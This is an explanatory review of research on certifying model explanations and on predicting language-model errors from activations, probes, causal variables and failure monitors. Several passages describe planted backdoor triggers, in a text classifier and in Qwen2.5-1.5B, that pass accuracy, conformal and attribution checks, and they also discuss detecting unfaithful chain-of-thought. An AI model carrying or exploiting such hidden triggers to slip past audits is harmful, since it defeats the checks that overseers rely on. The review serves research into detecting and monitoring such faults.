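Explanations can be unreliable when a model is trained on little data. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, trained a simple text classifier to predict which Telegram messages people would forward most. They measured the distance between the classifier's feature importances and a reference profile, where 0 means that the two point in the same direction. The distance was 0.13 after training on 4,000 messages and 0.33 after training on 300. They found the same trend with other kinds of classifier and on eight standard text datasets.

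Scarce data also means high epistemic uncertainty, and the different models that fit a small training set would plausibly give different explanations. Unstable explanations may therefore carry much the same information as disagreement within an ensemble. They couldn't help find individual errors in this experiment, because the distance is a single number for the whole model and is the same for every prediction.

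Shakhovska and colleagues argue that the distance gives an early warning that checks on predictions don't. With 300 training messages, the distance exceeded their limit of 0.20, while the conformal prediction sets still contained the right answer 91% of the time. But accuracy had fallen from 87% to 72%, which anyone checking predictions would have noticed.

They also describe a monitor that combines shifts in the inputs, explanation stability and the model's uncertainty. It tracked the rise in error over time without labels. Its rank correlation with the true error was 0.60 on Telegram and 0.90 on Reddit posts, over five periods each. However, the supplementary table behind these figures uses only ordinary confidence, measured as the average of one minus the largest probability.

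Their multimodal test also succeeded without explanations. It combined two classifiers for video clips, one for the words and one for the sound and images together. Each classifier's weight depended on its confidence and a measure of input shift, so a classifier whose inputs had shifted counted less. When they corrupted the words, the combined error was 43.1%, against 51.1% when both classifiers counted equally or in proportion to their confidence. This is good evidence for checking each classifier's inputs, but it doesn't show whether attributions reveal errors.

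### The separation theorem

The main result in the same paper is a theorem about "prediction-side" checks, which depend only on the inputs, correct answers and model outputs in the test data. Accuracy, calibration error and conformal coverage are examples. By this theorem, two models can get identical results on every such check even though one has an explanation arbitrarily far from the reference (short of the maximum) and is less accurate in use by any margin below 50 percentage points.

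The proof uses an input feature v that is zero throughout the test data. Take two models with the scores

f = 2x and f′ = 2x + 8v

Both predict "yes" when the score is positive. On the test data v is always zero, so the models give the same output for every test input. Suppose v is 1 for some inputs after deployment. For x = −1 and v = 1, f gives −2 and correctly predicts "no", while f′ gives 6 and predicts "yes". The gradient with respect to v is 0 for f and 8 for f′, so someone who looked at the gradients beforehand could tell the models apart. This is the same situation as the black corner pixels in the handwritten digits.

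In a simulation with a planted weight of 8, Shakhovska and colleagues confirmed that the two models agreed on every test prediction. In use, the sound model was 82% accurate and the other was 41% accurate. They also proved that the results of the checks stay close when v is almost always near zero instead of exactly zero.

The manuscript lists no journal, so it is safest to assume it has not yet been peer reviewed. The central proof is short and easy to verify, but its implications are more doubtful.

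One problem is that "fidelity" in the theorem means how close a model's explanation is to a reference profile, which in the proof is the sound model's own profile. This differs from faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it. A gradient of 8 is a perfectly faithful description of f′, yet f′ counts as having low fidelity. To use the measure, an auditor needs a reference model already known to be sound.

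Whether checking explanations reveals the planted weight also depends on the type of explanation. For a linear model, SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between the feature's value and its average. In the test data, v and its average are both zero, so v's SHAP value is 8 × (0 − 0) = 0, the same as for the sound model. An auditor who compared SHAP values on the test data would therefore find no difference between f and f′.

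Detection does not require access to the model's weights either. An auditor could set v to 1 in an ordinary input, run the model again and see the output change. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify a model against such faults before deployment without access to its weights and activations. This follows only if the auditor must use inputs like those in the test data. Guessing which change to try may be hard in practice, especially when the trigger is an unknown phrase, but finding such a phrase from a large language model's gradients is hard too.

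Their experiments with planted triggers show how much depends on these details. In one, they added a rare cue to Telegram messages in the heavily forwarded class before training. With the strongest attack, the classifier predicted heavy forwarding for 88% of other messages that carried the cue, up from 28%. Conformal coverage stayed at its target, and accuracy on similarly altered data rose. The explanation distance increased with the attack from 0.10 to 0.18 but remained below their limit of 0.20, so the explanation check would have passed the compromised model.

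They repeated the attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. When a fifth of one class contained the trigger phrase in training, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, and coverage on clean text was again unaffected. The attributions did not reveal the trigger either. They acknowledge this limit of the method. Although they ran each level of the attack only once, the attributions clearly failed because they were computed on clean text, where the trigger never appeared.

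The theorem gives good reason not to treat high test accuracy as proof that a model will behave well on different inputs. It doesn't support using attributions to find individual errors, because the two models in the proof make exactly the same mistakes on the test data, so the difference between their explanations can't identify any of them. An attribution for f′ would highlight v once it becomes active, but so would a simple check for nonzero values in features that had always been zero.

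## Internal signals in language models as predictors of error

A language model's layers calculate thousands of activations for every token it processes. These numbers might differ when the model makes an error, even if the answer looks just like a correct one. Looking for such differences requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell the use of their models usually don't provide.

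### How a correctness probe works

A correctness probe predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is right. To train one, researchers ask the model questions with known answers and mark each answer right (1) or wrong (0). They also record the activations at one chosen place, such as the last token of the question in one of the middle layers, which gives a list of several thousand numbers x₁, …, x_d for each question. The probe is usually a logistic regression:

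P(answer is right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b)))

Training adjusts the probe's weights w and constant b to minimize log loss on the marked answers, while the language model stays the same. Researchers try several layers and token positions and keep the combination that works best on held-out questions. The probe's output on a new question is a confidence score.

This procedure does not ensure that the probe responds to mistakes. Suppose the model answers 100 questions about capital cities and gets 90 right, then answers 100 about birthdays and gets 30 right. A probe that detects only the topic would give every capital question a score of 0.9 and every birthday question 0.3. It would be perfectly calibrated and have a failure AUROC of 0.81, but within either topic it would do no better than chance. A probe can also respond to difficulty, if hard questions produce recognizable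 activations whether or not the model answers them correctly.

A topic detector is still useful if the mix of questions stays the same, since flagging every birthday question would catch 70 of the 80 errors, but it would be useless on a dataset of only birthday questions. Researchers can check whether a probe is just detecting topics by measuring AUROC within each topic, by comparing the probe with a classifier that is given only the text of the question, or by testing pairs of inputs that differ only in the error.

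In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how probing studies from 2016 to 2019 produced a rich catalogue of the information present in activations. They caution that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of that information.

### Whether probes transfer

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) reports that error detection worked best when it used a model's activations at the tokens that contain the exact answer. If a model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies inland", the most useful activations are those at "Canberra". Earlier studies had mostly used the last generated token or an average over tokens. Many other detection methods also improved when they used the exact-answer tokens. The tests covered four language models with 7 or 8 billion weights and ten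 datasets, including trivia, mathematics and film reviews.

The harder question is whether a probe still works on data unlike its training data. Farquhar and colleagues had found that their probe got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. A newer test comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks:

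| Task | What the model does |
|---|---|
| IOI (indirect object identification) | Completes "Anna and Ben went to the station. Ben gave a ticket to" with "Anna" |
| PriceTag | Decides whether an item's price lies between two bounds |
| RAVEL | Retrieves facts |
| MMLU | Answers multiple-choice exam questions |
| UnlearnHP | Follows an instruction |

For each task, probes were trained on ordinary prompts and then tested on prompts changed in two ways that lowered the model's accuracy but did not change the rule for the right answer. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.955 on ordinary PriceTag prompts, which fell to 0.627 when the currency format changed. On IOI, the AUROC fell from 0.822 to 0.607 with names from another language and to 0.444 with rephrased sentences. It fell less on RAVEL, from 0.895 to 0.808 and 0.858 under the two changes.

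These changes are milder than a move to a new dataset. A probe that detects a general sign of error should still work when the currency symbol changes, so this probe had presumably learned something about the form of the prompts. The model's token probabilities also became less useful. On IOI, the best confidence score based on them fell from 0.935 to 0.650 when the sentences were rephrased.

### Finding a causal variable by swapping activations

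Huang and colleagues argue that a signal is more likely to survive such changes if it comes from activations that the model uses to solve the task. They start with a simple rule that describes how the model gets its right answers. For IOI, the rule finds which of the two people introduced at the start is not mentioned again, then outputs that person's name. The intermediate result is a variable that is either "first" or "second". In the sentence about the station, its value is "first", because Anna comes first and Ben is repeated.

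To find where the model stores this variable, researchers run the model on two prompts and copy part of its activations from one run into the other.

| Prompt | Position | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base: "Anna and Ben went to the station. Ben gave a ticket to" | First | Anna |
| Source: "Carl and Dana sat in a café. Carl passed the menu to" | Second | Dana |

They then let the base run continue with the copied part. If that part stores the position, the answer should change from "Anna" to "Ben", the second name in the base prompt. If it stores the name itself, the answer should change to "Dana". If it has nothing to do with the answer, the answer should stay "Anna".

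The position may not be stored in any single number. It may correspond to a direction in the space of activations, or to several directions that together form a subspace. If P is the operation that keeps only the part of an activation inside the subspace, the swap is

new activation = base − P(base) + P(source)

For example, if the base activation is (4, 1), the source activation is (9, −1) and the second number stores the position, the new activation is (4, −1).

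Huang and colleagues find the subspace with distributed alignment search. This method swaps the values in the subspace between many random pairs of prompts, uses the rule to work out what each answer should become, and adjusts the subspace to make those answers as probable as possible. The share of swaps that produce the expected answer measures how well the subspace matches the variable.

### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

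Counterfactual simulation tests whether a new run of the model has computed this variable properly. It needs verified prompts, which the model answered correctly. Suppose the new prompt is "Chloé and Mathieu waited outside. Mathieu handed an umbrella to", and the model answers "Chloé", the first name. Researchers copy the position activations from this run into the runs on 20 verified prompts. Each of those runs should now give the first name in its own prompt. If 18 of them do, the score is 0.9. Another version of the score uses the probabilities of the first few tokens instead of counting answers.

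A model could reach "Chloé" without working out the position, perhaps through a habit that happens to give the right name here. The copied activations would then contain no clear position, and the verified runs would give mixed answers. Using many verified prompts averages out the effects of their wording.

Huang and colleagues allow the expected position to come from either the model's answer or the new prompt. Suppose the model clearly computes "second" when the right value is "first", and answers accordingly. Comparing the computed position with the model's answer would show perfect agreement and miss the error. Comparing it with the prompt would catch the error, but working out the position from the prompt requires the rule, and in this task the rule gives the right answer directly. A task that a short program can solve doesn't need an error detector, so the IOI results are best read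 as a test of the principle.

Value probing takes less compute because it avoids the extra runs. Researchers train a linear classifier on the verified prompts to tell "first" from "second" using the position activations. On a new prompt, the score is the larger of the classifier's two probabilities. Probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 give a score of 0.97. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give a score of 0.55, which suggests that the activations don't clearly encode either position. Because the score measures how clear the position is, value probing can also miss a position that is clear but wrong.

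Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, whereas a correctness probe does. This is an advantage when errors are rare or expensive to collect.

### How well the methods predicted errors

On ordinary prompts, simulation predicted failures on IOI with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.935 for the best confidence score. But it did worse than an ordinary probe on the last token on PriceTag (0.907 against 0.955), and worse than confidence on MMLU (0.785 against 0.810).

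The differences were larger on changed prompts. The table shows results for one of the two prompt changes for each task. The confidence column uses the best of the four versions tested (two choices of tokens, each at two temperatures). This favours confidence somewhat, because nobody would know in advance which version to pick.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, causal variable | Value probing | Simulation |
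|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| IOI, language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, worked examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, longer inputs | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.860 |

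Simulation was best in eight of the ten changed conditions. Huang and colleagues report that it improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines, by which they seem to mean percentage points. The earlier method with the highest average AUROC, about 0.72, was confidence in the first few tokens.

Some of the improvement comes from choosing better activations. Moving an ordinary correctness probe from the last token to the causal variable raised its average over the ten conditions from 0.71 to 0.78. This made almost no difference on MMLU and UnlearnHP, presumably because the two locations were nearly the same. Value probing averaged about 0.75, so knowing where the variable is stored does not guarantee a good score.

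Confidence has its clearest win on UnlearnHP with longer inputs, where the version based on the probabilities of the answer tokens scored 0.931. The choice of tokens matters on this task because the answers are free text. On UnlearnHP's rephrased prompts, the same version scored 0.491, no better than chance, while simulation scored 0.772. Confidence in the answer tokens was also at chance on ordinary PriceTag prompts.

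The main limitation is that somebody must identify the mechanism first. IOI and PriceTag have known rules. For MMLU, Huang and colleagues could use only the multiple-choice format, since a question about international law and one about abstract algebra have little else in common. On MMLU, simulation therefore did only slightly better than confidence with distracting text, and worse on ordinary questions. They argue that partial knowledge of a mechanism is already useful and that automated methods may find more mechanisms. Their way of locating variables also assumes that the model stores them linearly, which isn't always true.

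Simulation is expensive as well. With 20 verified prompts, each new answer requires about 20 further runs of the model.

Huang and colleagues also found that representations with higher swap accuracy generally predicted errors better, until swap accuracy approached 100%. Some representations in early layers had strong causal effects on the answer but predicted errors poorly. A likely reason is that the model computes these early steps easily whether or not its final answer is right.

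### Corrupted arithmetic

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, planted errors in the model's own replies to earlier steps, and had the model continue. For example, a problem might first ask how many pens there are in 12 boxes of 8, and then how many remain after a quarter are sold. The researchers changed the correct 96 to 97 in the model's earlier reply. Together with the uncorrupted versions, this produced 1,400 traces.

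They used five kinds of error: adding one, applying the wrong operation, using the wrong unit, multiplying by ten, and swapping a percentage for its complement (such as 70% for 30%). They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion weights, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, for five variants in total.

The study trained a linear probe to distinguish corrupted contexts from clean ones. Each corrupted context had a clean partner with the same question and steps, so the probe could not rely on problem difficulty. Its AUROC was above 0.98 in every variant, barely changed on new problems, and stayed above 0.91 for kinds of error absent from its training data. The paired contexts still differed in the corrupted number, so surface cues such as an unusual magnitude may have helped.

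When Goel and colleagues used the same probe to predict which corrupted traces would end in failure, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53. They had also preregistered the hypothesis that a probe score that stays high over several steps would predict failure better than a brief peak, but the data did not support it.

Part of this contrast follows from how the probe was trained. Every corrupted trace had the same label, whether or not the model recovered, so training did not teach the probe to rank some corrupted traces above others. A probe trained on the final outcomes might have done better. The result shows that detecting a fault is different from predicting its consequences, but it doesn't establish whether the activations contain information about those consequences.

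The definition of failure is also narrow. A trace counted as a failure only if the final answer was wrong with the corruption and right without it. The models without extended reasoning solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, and corruption lowered this by 4 to 8 percentage points, so most of their wrong answers would have been wrong anyway and did not count as failures. The near-chance AUROC is therefore for predicting whether the planted error changed the outcome, not whether the answer was wrong.

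Goel and colleagues claim only that the corruption can be decoded from the activations. One of their experiments suggests that the decoded signal does not cause the wrong answers. When the probe raised an alarm, they had the model redo the previous step and replaced the corrupted value with the new one. The probe then raised alarms on only 32% to 39% of traces, down from 96% to 100%, but accuracy did not improve to match. Redoing the step made correct answers wrong at nearly the same rate as it fixed wrong ones.

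### Hazards in patients' messages

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in medicine. The researchers gave the language model Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short patient cases and asked it to identify those that needed action, such as cases involving a dangerous drug interaction. The model's responses identified 65 of the 144 cases that physicians had judged hazardous, or 45%. But a probe on the model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

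Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-percentage-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions. Subtracting the two figures doesn't mean much, because an AUROC measures ranking, while 45% is the share of hazards caught at one cut-off. The 45% also depends on a program that searched the responses for phrases such as "call your doctor". A better version, which recognized more ways of recommending action, raised the share to 72.9%.

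The way the cases were assembled may also partly explain the probe's success. A physician wrote half of them, and the rest were real messages from patients.

| Source | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

A classifier that labeled every physician-written case hazardous and every real message harmless would have an AUROC of 0.83 without using any medical information. The probe clearly did better, but differences in writing style could account for some of its score. Consistent with this, its AUROC was already 0.964 at layer 0, before most of the model's processing. Testing the probe separately on each half of the data would be more informative.

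Basu and colleagues trained the hazard probe on physicians' labels for the cases, not on whether the model's responses were right, so even a perfect probe would not by itself show whether a response was correct. It could still help to find errors, as they suggest, if someone flagged every case where the probe indicated a hazard and the response did not indicate one. The probe would then be a second classifier whose disagreement with the model serves as a warning, much as in DECIDER. A fair test would compare it with an ordinary classifier trained on the text of the same 400 cases.

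One of their measurements comes closer to predicting errors. They calculated the difference between the model's average activations on the 65 hazards it caught and on the 79 it missed. Position along the direction of this difference separated caught from missed hazards with an AUROC of 0.814 (95% confidence interval 0.738 to 0.887). They seem to have used the same 144 cases to calculate the direction and to test it. With 3,584 activations per case, that could make the separation look considerably better than it would be on new cases.

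Correcting the errors was harder than detecting them. Pushing the activations strongly along this direction made the model catch 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed, but also made it miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. Another method identified 3,695 internal features associated with hazards, but raising the 20 most relevant ones changed none of the model's decisions.

### Errors in attribution graphs

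While probes summarize a model's state at one place, an attribution graph describes how the parts of a calculation contribute to one another. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) explains that researchers first build a replacement model by substituting a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, for some of the original's dense layers. For a given prompt, the graph has one node for each input token, active feature and candidate next token. Each arrow is weighted by how much one node contributes to another. Unlike the attributions that Ye and Durrett used for error detection, the graph includes the steps between input and output.

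In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that the computational graphs of faulty steps in written reasoning differ in structure from those of sound steps, and they report that a verifier can learn the difference. They also corrected some faulty reasoning by intervening on individual features, which is better evidence than correlation alone that those features were involved in the errors.

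However, the signs of error were highly specific to the kind of reasoning, so a verifier trained on arithmetic may well miss a mistake in logic. Anyone applying the method to a new kind of problem would probably have to collect labeled examples first, as with correctness probes. The graph also describes the replacement model, so it can mislead wherever that model behaves differently from the original.

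### A robot monitor with statistical guarantees

A robot that fails can damage equipment or injure someone, so a monitor has to warn early. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a monitor for models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its probe, VLA-TuG, is a small recurrent network, so it combines the model's current activations with those from earlier in the attempt. At each step it gives a failure score, and it raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

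For failed attempts, the probe was trained only on activations from before the failure. Later activations might teach it to recognize a bowl that has already dropped instead of one that is about to drop. Another AI model, Gemini, used the videos to label when each failure began, so the timing is only as accurate as those labels.

The threshold comes from a separate set of calibration attempts. The user chooses a maximum false alarm rate α and a minimum early detection rate β, the share of failures for which the alarm comes no later than the failure. A statistical procedure called Learn-then-Test looks for thresholds that satisfy both conditions, with this guarantee:

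P(false alarm rate ≤ α and early detection rate ≥ β) ≥ 1 − δ

In the experiments, δ was 0.1, so the chance that a certified threshold misses either target is at most 10%. If the calibration data cannot support both targets, the procedure returns no threshold. The conformal methods used for comparison limit only false alarms, and a monitor that never raises an alarm would also meet that limit.

With both rates and the share π of attempts that fail, Bayes' rule gives a lower bound on the probability that an alarm is correct:

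P(failure | alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

If α is 0.2, β is 0.6 and half of all attempts fail, at least 75% of alarms are correct. If only one attempt in ten fails, the bound drops to 25%. A monitor that is trustworthy on an unreliable robot can therefore give mostly false alarms on a reliable one, even with the same error rates.

Podolinsky and colleagues tested the guarantee in 14 runs on simulated tasks, with false alarm targets from 10% to 50%.

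| | Tasks seen in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm target met | All certified runs | 40% to 86% of certified runs |
| Early detection target met | All certified runs | 57% to 90% of certified runs |

The ranges cover the different targets. For targets of 15% and above, the procedure left 4 to 7 of the 14 runs uncertified. Like conformal prediction, the procedure requires exchangeable data, so its guarantee covers only new attempts at the seen tasks. The results on unseen tasks are purely empirical, but they are much better than those of one conformal method, which met its false alarm target in at most 21% of runs on such tasks. These percentages are rough because there were only 14 runs.

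The probe's ability to identify failures also declined on unseen tasks, and no choice of threshold can restore it. The study measures this ability by the probe's early detection rate, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score at most 20%. The probe scored 67.8% on seen tasks and 39.0% on tasks that needed a skill missing from its training. On a real robot, it scored 47.6% on seen tasks and 25.8% on unseen ones. It was still the best method in four of the six comparisons on unseen tasks.

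### Judging an interpretation by the failures it predicts

Most of these studies use an internal signal to predict failures. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that an interpretation should also be tested by whether it can predict failures. An account of a model's mechanisms could reveal a fragile shortcut that benchmark scores don't show, before the shortcut fails. For this to work, they say, a claim about a mechanism must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

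Their example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and picks the masculine form "el doctor". Researchers find a neuron that controls this choice. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might then represent doctors, which would mean the model is biased, or men, which would mean the neuron is harmless. Both interpretations fit the training data perfectly, but they lead to different predictions for a sentence about a female doctor, so that sentence can show which is right.

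The topic detector for capitals and birthdays has the same ambiguity, and a dataset of birthdays alone would resolve it. Huang and colleagues make a similar proposal on a smaller scale. They would prefer whichever representation of a variable better predicts whether the model's answers are right, if two have about the same swap accuracy.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that different features can appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to decide which is the real cause. Another serious obstacle is that an interpretation can stop being true when the inputs change. In one case they cite, a feature linked to a model's refusals in chat did not carry over to ordinary web text. Predictions based on familiar inputs may therefore fail on unfamiliar ones, where they would be most valuable. They assess four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. Probes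 do relatively well, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two.

Another objection is that successful predictions don't establish that an interpretation is correct. The system that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, which highlights punctuation whenever its answer is wrong, would predict failures perfectly without explaining anything. Conversely, the early-layer representations that predicted errors poorly had strong effects on the model's answers. Predicting failures is therefore a better test of whether an interpretation is useful than of whether it is correct.

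Lee and colleagues mostly have in mind predicting which kinds of input will cause trouble, such as sentences about female doctors. Developers could turn these into test sets before releasing a model. That is easier than predicting whether a particular answer is wrong, because the developers can check the outputs afterwards. Current methods may not be good enough even for this easier task. Barez and colleagues, who survey the field with AI safety in mind, say it is not clear that the methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss.
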